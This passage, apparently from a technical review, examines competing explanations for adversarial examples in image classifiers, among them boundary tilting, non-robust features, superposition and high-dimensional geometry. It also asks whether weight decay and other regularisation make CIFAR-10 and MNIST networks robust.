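The researchers regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, since they are plausible images that the classifier gets wrong. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that networks that were more accurate on new images were also more robust to on-manifold examples. Robustness to ordinary attacks did not depend on the amount of training data. This is some evidence against an explanation based on overfitting, because more data should reduce overfitting and therefore the tilt. Leftover random weights fit the result better, since training on more images of the same kind wouldn't change them.

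In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used data with no low-variance directions. Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, so the data vary equally in every direction. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. They then searched for errors by moving points while keeping them on the sphere. On the inner sphere, a point's nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

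A theorem in the same paper explains how rare errors can be so close. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from the other points when they all lie together in a cap at one pole. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far. In n dimensions, the average distance to a cap containing a share μ of the points is about

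Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a 1% error rate and n = 500, the distance is about 0.10. Doubling it would require lowering the error rate to about one in 600,000. The bound holds for any classifier, whether or not its boundary is tilted.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of 500 perpendicular directions. This network classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. On a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't. With 50 million training points, all the coefficients were within the range.

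The spheres are proof that adversarial examples don't require low-variance directions. But the spheres may be a poor model of photographs, because the same search found no errors when they had fewer than 100 dimensions, and a single class of CIFAR-10 photographs has about 20 dimensions by nearest-neighbour estimates.

### Perturbations that teach a second network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that adversarial directions are empty. It reports the experiment that Shamir and colleagues explained with dimples, in which a second network trains only on adversarially perturbed images, each labelled as the class the attack aimed for. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about two grey levels per value if spread evenly. The table gives accuracy on unaltered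 test images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row provides the strongest evidence. In that row, every visible dog might be labeled "frog", so a network that relied on visible content would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The second network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to new photographs.

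With random labels, some of the accuracy comes from faint traces of what a person would recognise in the target class, which a perturbation can also add to an image. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that these traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. They are less likely to explain the accuracy with fixed relabelling, where the much stronger visible content of each image points to the wrong answer.

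Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard networks use "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, adversarial examples arise partly from the data. To test this, they built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set whose images kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under attacks of L2 length 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%.

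They contrast their results with boundary tilting, which they interpret as attributing adversarial examples to overfitting on a finite sample. The contrast is fair for the half-noise problem with corrupted images, where the hard-margin SVM tilted to fit chance patterns, but it is less fair for tilting in general.

### When a low-variance direction predicts the label

A boundary may also tilt because a low-variance direction helps to classify new images. Suppose two classes are normally distributed in the plane. Along the first direction, their means are at 1 and −1, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Along the second, their means are at only 0.02 and −0.02, but the standard deviation is 0.01.

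Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for how much such a direction is worth under attack. First scale the feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, and let y be 1 or −1 according to the class. The feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(**x**). If an attacker can move each input by an L2 distance of ε, what remains is

usefulness under attack = average of y·f(**x**) − ε/σ

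where σ is the standard deviation of all the data along that direction. The smaller the variance, the more the attack costs.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when used alone | 16% | 2.3% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness when ε = 0.1 | 0.64 | −3.6 |

The best linear classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives **w** = (1, 200). Its error rate is 1.3%, its deviation angle is 89°, and the class means lie only 0.025 from its boundary. The means lie a distance of 1 from the nearest centroid classifier's boundary, but that classifier gets 16% of inputs wrong.

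The second direction is a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and also a low-variance direction along which the boundary tilts. Because no linear classifier is more accurate, these adversarial examples are type 1 in Tanay and Griffin's scheme, meaning that they result from tilt that improves accuracy. The two views describe the same boundary here and differ only on how much of a deep network's tilt improves accuracy.

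They also agree on what adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues analysed it for two normal distributions and found that it leaves the means alone but inflates the estimated variances, by relatively more where the variance is small. If σ² is the true variance along a direction, the inflated value is

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the attack (this λ is not the penalty strength used earlier). With 1/λ = 0.01, the weights in the example change from (1, 200) to about (1, 1.8). The tilt falls to 60° and the distance from the means to the boundary grows to 0.49, but the error rate rises to 15%. This supports the conjecture of Kim and colleagues that adversarial training reduces tilt, and adds that the tilt may have been worth having. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that the exact alignment seen in the plane need not occur in more dimensions.

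Goh examined the principal components of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs and found that the low-variance components were both less robust and less useful. No single component was fragile and highly predictive, but Goh could construct such features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile components that each predict the label slightly. The other was to mix a robust, useful component with a fragile, useless one, which also meets the formal definition of such a feature. The second construction is essentially what Tanay, Andrews and Griffin did when they tilted a digit classifier by hand. It produces type 2 adversarial examples, in which the extra tilt does not improve accuracy.

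The relabelling experiment should give different results for these constructions. An attack on the mixed feature mostly changes its useless part, and the useful part still indicates the original class. A second network trained on the relabelled images would then learn the wrong labels and fail on ordinary test images. Since the second networks succeeded, standard attacks on deep networks must exploit at least some informative directions.

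### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Standard attacks don't find every kind of adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack designed to avoid shared features. Each step pushes the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, towards the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per value, giving each image the label of the next class.

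| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Second network's accuracy on the true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Second network's agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools its target almost as often, but the second network learned practically nothing about the true classes from the attack's perturbations. It learned the wrong labels instead, as a person would from the same images.

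These examples don't transfer even to networks trained on the same images, so they probably depend more on chance features of the individual network, such as its random starting weights, than on chance patterns in the training set. Their cause therefore seems closer to the leftover weights described by Melamed and colleagues than to the SVM's overfitting.

Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a deep network vulnerable. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the training labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them. It then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.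 This result is similar to the half-noise problem with corrupted images, but in a deep network.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will not help while such features remain. But Nakkiran's attack works 98.6% of the time without useful features, so removing those features alone might leave a standard network almost as easy to fool. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of adversarial example and calls the blind spots of one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

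### Regions that fill the image space

Salvatore and colleagues study a network's whole "perceptual manifold" for a class rather than single perturbations. They define this manifold as all the images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

They measure its dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is spread equally. The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, where an image has 3,072 dimensions, they found:

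| | Network's region for a class | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | at least 500 | about 20 |

The paper's main comparison, 3,060 against 20, mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large by either measure. The researchers argue that a region with so many dimensions fills so much of the image space that every image, including those of other classes, must be close to it.

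A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube of side 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the full difference remains there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly as large as the real region.

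That still corresponds to a distance of about 7, whereas an attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.7. The model therefore explains why higher-dimensional regions are closer, but not why they are close enough for imperceptible attacks.

They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, which lay farther from both random noise and real photographs. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. A few of their lowest-dimensional regions produced samples that a person could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and those of more robust networks had fewer.

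The correlation is impressive, but high dimension can't be sufficient for adversarial examples. The linear SVM for the half-noise problem has no adversarial examples, yet sampling its region for one class in the same way would change the initial noise in only one direction, giving a participation ratio of nearly 10,000 out of 10,000. By this measure the SVM is as badly misaligned as a standard network. Photographs are also a narrow standard for human perception, since people still recognise a cat in a photograph with added noise, and such images vary in every dimension.

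Salvatore and colleagues discuss the rival explanations but don't test them directly. They cite Tanay and Griffin's arguments against the linear explanation and don't object to tilting, but they say that researchers have studied decision boundaries only near the data and have never studied the regions' overall dimension. They reject the off-manifold view as a complete explanation because Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples. They also argue against the features view, because dropping particular features wouldn't explain why robust networks compress their regions as a whole.

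Their account and the tilting account imply different ways for a classifier to become robust. It can ignore low-variance directions, as the SVM does with the noisy half, which removes the tilt and leaves its regions with almost full dimension. Or it can lose confidence when an image moves along those directions off the submanifold, which makes its regions thinner. The 18 networks seem to do the second, at least to some extent.

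### Many features in few dimensions

Researchers who study networks' internal workings have also proposed that adversarial examples may arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many interfering features together.

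Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Suppose the network represents all 100 features with vectors of length 1, spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. The squared dot products between one feature and all 100, including itself, then add up to 100/20 = 5. Before the final ReLU, the gradient of that feature's output with respect to the inputs therefore has length √5, or about 2.2, compared with 1 if there were no interference. As in the linear explanation, many small contributions add up, but here they come from overlapping features instead of pixels.

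Such a network packs in more features when they occur together less often. Gorton and Lewis varied this frequency and showed that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Networks that pair up features in opposite directions were one exception, as they were less vulnerable than the trend would suggest. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness affect each other in these models.

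For a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal signals from a small number of active features, and found that the signals of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. This evidence is indirect because the signals might be easier to reconstruct if robust networks represent fewer features, whether or not those features overlap.

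Superposition could reconcile the relabelling experiment with the noisy appearance of perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack combines many useful features that are unrelated except that they interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this more closely with the features view by arguing that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to represent. It reports that the removed features had more interference on average than those that remained. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise treats interference as a consequence of representing more features than there are dimensions.

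Superposition doesn't require low-variance directions. If the input features are independent and equally variable, the data have the same variance in every direction, as they do on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. However, the small networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so they are weak evidence of how much of an image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

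The relabelling experiment shows whether a perturbation is informative, and principal component analysis shows how much the data vary along it. None of these studies reports both measurements for the same perturbations of a deep network, and neither do Paiton and colleagues. If the perturbations follow low-variance directions and a second network learns nothing from them, overfitting or leftover weights are the likely cause. If they follow low-variance directions and the second network does learn from them, the tilt is type 1. If the data vary as much along the perturbations as along a typical direction, tilting towards low-variance directions is not the explanation, and superposition or the geometry of the spheres becomes more plausible.

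A more direct test would be to train a network that first projects each CIFAR-10 image onto the 216 principal components that hold 95% of the variance, and then attack the whole system through the pixels. If the discarded low-variance directions are mostly empty, the network should become much more robust and lose little accuracy. If they contain useful features, the gain in robustness should come with a larger loss of accuracy. The network's regions would still have very high dimension, because its output would not depend on the other 2,856 directions, so a large gain in robustness would also count against the explanation of Salvatore and colleagues. A small gain would be harder to interpret, since the submanifold is curved and an attack could leave it while staying within the span of those 216 components.

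## Whether regularisation protects deep networks

If deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit, enough regularisation should move their boundaries away from the images, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's SVMs on raw pixels. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tried a weight penalty on a deep network and saw no benefit, though later experiments with weight decay were more encouraging, at least for small networks. But theorists have since proved that gradient descent can produce a fragile network without any overfitting, and that a light L2 penalty does not prevent this.

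### The L1 penalty that stalled training

Goodfellow and colleagues first compared weight penalties with adversarial training in logistic regression, where both have a simple form. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε lowers y·s(**x**) by ε‖**w**‖₁, where ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖**w**‖₁ − y·s(**x**)))

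An L1 penalty adds λ‖**w**‖₁ to the ordinary loss instead. Suppose an image has y·s(**x**) = 10 and ε‖**w**‖₁ = 3. The attack raises its loss from 0.00005 to 0.0009, which is still almost nothing, but an L1 penalty with λ = ε adds 3. The penalty keeps shrinking the weights even when the margin is so large that adversarial training has almost no effect on them. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the penalty to overestimate the attack's effect even more in deep networks, because it counts every unit's weights as if an attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each unit.

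Their experiment on MNIST seemed to confirm this. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. An L1 penalty on the first layer, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, kept the network's error on the training set above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but gave "no regularization benefit".

A rough calculation shows why such a small coefficient can be too large. A first layer of 240 units with 784 inputs each has at least 188,160 weights. If their average magnitude is 0.05, the penalty is at least 23.5, about ten times the loss of a network that guesses at random among ten digits.

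Goodfellow and colleagues also report that dropout, which switches off random units during training, gives no significant protection. Training on randomly perturbed digits didn't help either. With random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the error under FGSM was still between 86% and 90%.

The L1 result is weak evidence against regularisation in general. Galloway and colleagues point out that it comes from a single trial, that the network's depth and training time are not reported, and that the penalty may have been combined with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues also do not report the error under attack for the networks with smaller penalties, so those networks may have become somewhat more robust without becoming more accurate.

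### A thousand times more weight decay

Tanay and Griffin tried again in 2018 with L2 weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and MNIST. They expected weight decay to work as it does in a linear classifier, where the length of the weight vector sets how many images influence the boundary. A ReLU network is linear close to each image, so its score there is approximately

s(**x**) = ‖∇ₓs‖ · d(**x**)

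The length of the gradient takes the place of ‖**w**‖, but it varies from image to image. Weight decay shrinks the weights in every layer, which tends to shorten all these gradients, so correctly classified images keep contributing to the loss.

Two LeNets were trained for 50 epochs each, one with a weight decay of 0.0001 and the other with 0.1. The network with the higher weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, against 1.6% for the other, and its training error was nearly the same as its test error. Its filters were also smoother, and some were recognisable edge detectors.

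Tanay and Griffin then took one image of each digit and altered it until the network classified it as the next digit with 95% probability. Weight decay shrinks the scores, so the network trained with heavy weight decay might have needed a larger change to reach 95% even if its boundary had not moved. To correct for this, they rescaled each network's scores so that its median confidence on the test set was 95%. The network with heavy weight decay still needed larger changes, and these made more sense to a person.

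Ten digits are a small sample, but the result contradicts the claim that weight penalties never help. The benefit may not have come from preventing overfitting, however. Training took about 10,000 steps, and the momentum of 0.9 made each step effectively about ten times larger. Under these settings, a weight decay of 0.1 removes more than 99% of any weight that receives no other updates, while a weight decay of 0.0001 removes about 0.5%. The heavier decay would therefore also have erased most of the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues blame for adversarial examples, although LeNet's small filters probably have few weights that training on the digits leaves unchanged.

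### Scaling the loss or shifting the data

Galloway and colleagues describe weight decay and adversarial training as two changes to the same loss. For a linear classifier, training on images moved a distance ε towards the boundary gives each image a loss of

ln(1 + exp(−‖**w**‖ · (y·d(**x**) − ε)))

Weight decay reduces ‖**w**‖, which rescales the loss. Adversarial training raises ε, which shifts all the data towards the wrong side. For example, a correctly classified image 0.5 from the boundary has a loss of 0.007 when ‖**w**‖ = 10. Cutting ‖**w**‖ to 1 raises the loss to 0.47, and shifting the image by 0.4 instead raises it to 0.31. After either change, moving the boundary further from the image reduces the loss much more than it did before.

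With a shift of 0.6, the image counts as misclassified and its loss is 1.3. If the shift exceeds every image's distance from the best boundary, all the data are on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Weight decay never moves an image across the boundary, so Galloway and colleagues consider it the sounder method.

Their results for logistic regression on 3s and 7s are more mixed. Besides the classifier that started from the difference between the average digits, they trained others from random weights:

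| Training | Error on unaltered digits | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, starting from the average digits | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

So the L2 penalty does not need the special starting point, but adversarial training does much better against the attack used in training. The L1 penalty also beats the L2 penalty, as one would expect when the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Galloway and colleagues object that adversarial training concentrated the weights on a few pixels. Turning about twenty of those pixels fully on reduced the adversarially trained classifier to guessing, while the one with the L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both attacks.

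### A small network against a WideResNet

For CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues built a four-layer convolutional network with about 185,000 weights and a weight decay of 0.001. They compared it with a 32-layer WideResNet that was then the benchmark for robustness. Both networks were adversarially trained with the same attack, which changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, but the small network's adversarial training began only after the first 50 epochs.

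Against PGD, the WideResNet was more accurate for changes of up to about 40/255, and the small network was more accurate for larger ones. A change of 40/255 is five times the usual limit and easy to see, so the usual test of robustness favours the WideResNet. When the researchers swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, the small network classified 63.1% of the images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained WideResNet and 15.4% for an ordinary one. Random swaps test resistance to noise, which is weak evidence of how close the boundary is. An attack that changed at most 1% of the values, chosen using the gradient, succeeded about equally often against both adversarially trained networks (26.9% for the small one and 28.4% for the WideResNet).

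The comparison also mixes the effect of weight decay with the effects of size and depth. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists a weight decay of 0.0002 for the WideResNet, so that network was regularised too. A fairer test compares the small network with a copy trained the same way but without weight decay. Under PGD with changes below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by at most 6.8. Above 16/255, the copy without weight decay did better, though accuracy was only about 15% by then.

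That benefit is modest, and it came in addition to adversarial training, so it does not show that weight decay alone can make a CIFAR-10 network robust.

### Why depth weakens the effect

Tanay and Griffin concede that weight decay seems to help less as networks become more nonlinear. They leave open whether this limitation is fundamental, or superficial and perhaps fixable by controlling the scale of the scores. They suspect that a satisfying solution will need "profoundly new ideas in deep learning".

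The effect of shrinking weights compounds from layer to layer. In a ReLU network with l layers and no biases or normalisation, scaling every weight by a positive factor a scales every score by aˡ. Cutting every weight by 10% leaves 66% of the score in a four-layer network but only 3% in a 32-layer one. A weight decay strong enough to have an effect in a shallow network may therefore keep a deep one from fitting the data at all.

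Batch normalisation, by contrast, prevents weight decay on a unit's incoming weights from directly affecting the scores or the scale of the loss. It subtracts the unit's average input over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the incoming weights doubles both the input and the standard deviation, so the result does not change. Galloway and colleagues exclude normalisation from their analysis of depth, and their small network doesn't use it.

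A more basic problem is that a small weight penalty doesn't guarantee that the score will change little when an attacker changes the pixels. Suppose an early layer computes a feature with a standard deviation of 0.001, and normalisation multiplies it by 1,000. If the next layer gives the normalised feature a weight of 0.01, the L2 penalty on that weight is 0.0001λ, but the score changes by 10 for every unit of change in the original feature. Rescaling the inputs made the penalty ineffective in the same way in Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs, and a deep network can rescale its features at every layer.

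### Penalising the gradient instead of the weights

A penalty can instead act directly on how sensitive the network is to its pixels. Moving an image a short distance ε along the gradient of the loss ℓ raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓℓ‖. Adding this amount to the loss during training gives an input-gradient penalty:

ℓ(**x**) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(**x**)‖

It approximates adversarial training for small ε. Galloway and colleagues derive a similar expression for probabilities, in which adversarial training lowers the probability of the correct class by ε times the length of its gradient. If the attacker has a limit on the change to each pixel, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components replaces its length.

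This penalty would catch the faint feature, because it depends on how much the loss changes per unit of pixel change, however the layers divide the work between them. But scaling up the weights can reduce the penalty without moving the boundary. If an image is 0.5 from a linear boundary and ‖**w**‖ = 10, its softplus loss has a gradient of length 0.067. Raising ‖**w**‖ to 40 cuts that length to below 10⁻⁷, because the classifier is now so confident that the loss is almost flat. Weight decay discourages such large weights, so the two penalties can complement each other.

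The evidence for gradient penalties is better than the evidence for weight decay alone. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, the size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability to very small attacks. Qin and colleagues' method, which combines a gradient term with a penalty on departures from linearity, produced networks that were more robust to perturbations of size 8/255 than adversarial training did.

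### Small weights can mean a fragile network

Small weights might be the wrong goal even if the strength of the penalty were easy to choose. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with biases. Multiplying all the weights and biases of such a network by the same positive number changes the size of its outputs but not their signs. Robustness therefore depends only on the direction of θ, the vector of all weights and biases.

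Earlier theorems describe where that direction ends up. Suppose gradient descent takes extremely small steps on the logistic loss and at some point classifies every training image correctly with a low enough loss. The weights then keep growing, and their direction converges to a stationary point of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(**x**ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. For a linear SVM, minimising the length of the weight vector under the margin constraints gives the boundary furthest from the nearest image. In a deep network, small weights don't necessarily mean that the boundary is far from the images in pixel space.

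Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple dataset. With 784 pixels, it has 784 training images, half in each class. Each image has a value of 28 in one pixel, different for each image, and 0 everywhere else. Two networks each have one hidden unit per image. In the first, each unit has a weight of 2/28 on its image's pixel and a bias of −1. In the second, the weight is 1/28 and the bias is 0.

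| | Bias −1 | Bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on training images | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| L2 perturbation needed to change a label | 14 | about 1.4 |

With a bias of −1, an image activates its own unit and leaves every other unit well below its threshold. The other units sit exactly at their thresholds when the bias is 0, so any increase in their pixels activates them. If an attacker raises the 392 pixels that belong to the opposite class by just over 0.07 each, their units together outweigh the one correct unit. Both networks fit the data equally well, but the network with a bias of 0, which has smaller weights, is ten times easier to fool.

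The theorem extends this to trained networks. The training images must be nearly perpendicular to one another and not too numerous, and each class must contain a fair share of them. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions is then fragile, whatever its width or starting weights. A single perturbation, built by adding the images of one class and subtracting those of the other, changes the label of every training image when applied with the right sign. If there are about as many images as pixels and they are almost exactly perpendicular, the perturbation's length stays bounded as the number of pixels d grows, while the images have length √d. A robust network exists for the same data, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d.

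In experiments with between 100 and 1,000 dimensions, the same kind of perturbation worked on datasets far larger than the theorem covers. Varying the networks' width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the inputs were random points with random labels, so the networks could only memorise them, and the experiments provide no evidence about new images.

### Fragile without overfitting

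*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed that limitation. Its data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the points scatter around them. The training set needs only somewhat more than k examples, enough to include every cluster, and the number of examples can be much larger than d.

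They proved that a two-layer network trained to a low enough loss converges to one that classifies almost all new points correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes the label this network gives to almost any new point. The same perturbation works, up to its sign, for every network that training might converge to, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

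A comparison with a linear classifier shows why the number of clusters matters. Take d = 10,000 and k = 100, with exactly perpendicular centres of length 100. A linear classifier can add up the centres of one class, subtract those of the other and divide by d. Its score is then 1 or −1 at each centre, and each centre is 10 from the boundary. An attacker can cross that distance by moving a little along all 100 centres at once, because the contributions add up. A network with one unit per cluster, each with a high threshold, responds only to the nearest cluster, so an attacker has to move an input at a centre by 50. Frei and colleagues show that trained networks, though nonlinear, respond to all the clusters much as the linear classifier does.

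This is a serious objection to the overfitting explanation. The trained networks do well on new data, and every cluster has a consistent label, so there are no mislabelled examples to fit. The attack also doesn't use a low-variance direction. When the classes have equally many clusters, the shared perturbation runs along the line between the class means, which is the direction of the nearest centroid classifier's weight vector. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, that classifier's adversarial examples are type 0, the kind a linear classifier cannot avoid. A network could avoid them, but gradient descent doesn't find such a network.

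The result is closer to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that trained networks behave too much like linear classifiers. However, it covers only two-layer networks and nearly perpendicular clusters, and nobody has shown that photographs are arranged that way. The vulnerability it proves is also relative to √d and applies as d grows, so it doesn't predict how large a perturbation a particular image classifier can withstand.

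### What a light L2 penalty changes

A light L2 penalty reinforces this tendency because, among networks that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest weights has the lowest penalised loss. In the 784-pixel example, that is the fragile network. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe training with weight decay in the same terms. They cite a theorem that such a network at first stays close to its starting weights and eventually approaches a stationary point of the same minimisation problem. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so they use it only as a heuristic for ReLU networks.

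A heavy penalty, by contrast, can keep the outputs from ever reaching the required margin. For linear classifiers, it leads to the nearest centroid classifier. This would help little with Frei and colleagues' clusters, where the nearest centroid classifier is also easy to fool.

This is consistent with Melamed and colleagues' theorem that an L2 penalty removes vulnerability in directions the data do not use, because Frei and colleagues' perturbation combines cluster centres and so lies within the directions the data do use. Weight decay could therefore protect a network against the effects of leftover random weights but still leave it open to attacks that combine many informative features. That would fit the small gains in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

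Patel and Montúfar also report evidence more favourable to weight decay. They measure how densely a ReLU network's linear pieces are packed around the data, and find that this density is typically lower with stronger weight decay. When they trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, the density fell late in training, as did the average length of the output's gradient, while robustness rose. They suggest that a flatter output near the data makes the network harder to attack.

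They prove that the density limits the average gradient, but the link is loose because the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers amplify their inputs, which changes during training too. And a shorter gradient helps only if the scores do not shrink with it. Their theorem for networks with a single input rules out nearby adversarial examples only when the average gradient is small compared with the score.

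### Weight decay within adversarial training

Weight decay helps most clearly when it is part of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues noticed that published methods used weight decay values of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, and that researchers paid little attention to the choice. They trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with each value, using PGD with changes of up to 8/255, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table gives results for two WideResNets, the second twice as wide as the first.

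| Weight decay | Clean accuracy, narrower | Under AutoAttack, narrower | Clean accuracy, wider | Under AutoAttack, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | 86.21% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 86.73% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |

Robust accuracy rose by nearly six points in both networks, while clean accuracy changed by less than one point. Cross-sections through the input space showed that the highest of the three values gave larger margins around the images. These results fit Tanay and Griffin's account, which predicts that the boundary moves away from the images without changing many labels, although the cross-sections do not show whether the boundary had been tilted towards low-variance directions.

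Overfitting is at least part of the reason. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but its robust accuracy on test images began to fall earlier. Pang and colleagues kept the best version of each network from any point in training, so stopping in time does not fully explain the benefit in the table. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not remove the benefit either.

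The size of the benefit depends on the training method. For TRADES, another form of adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added between two and four points under AutoAttack, which made it the most robust method on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time. For two faster methods, the same change added only one to one and a half points. Differences of this size can make a new defence appear better than existing ones simply because it used a better weight decay.

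Recent theory also connects overfitting with poor robustness on new data, but less directly. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a regression whose labels contain noise of variance σ². If the model's slope is at most L, its ordinary training loss is R and an attacker can move inputs by ρ, then its loss under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

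σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A model can therefore have a gentle slope and look robust on its training data while doing badly on new data, because it has fitted the noise. But the same model has a gap of at least 0.24 without any attack, so the theorem does little to explain image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images and fail only under attack.

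Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved far more since 2020 than weight decay alone could explain. Pang and colleagues' best networks reached between 54% and 55% under AutoAttack, while the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark reached 75.28% at the same limit of 8/255. An attacker can still fool that model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.
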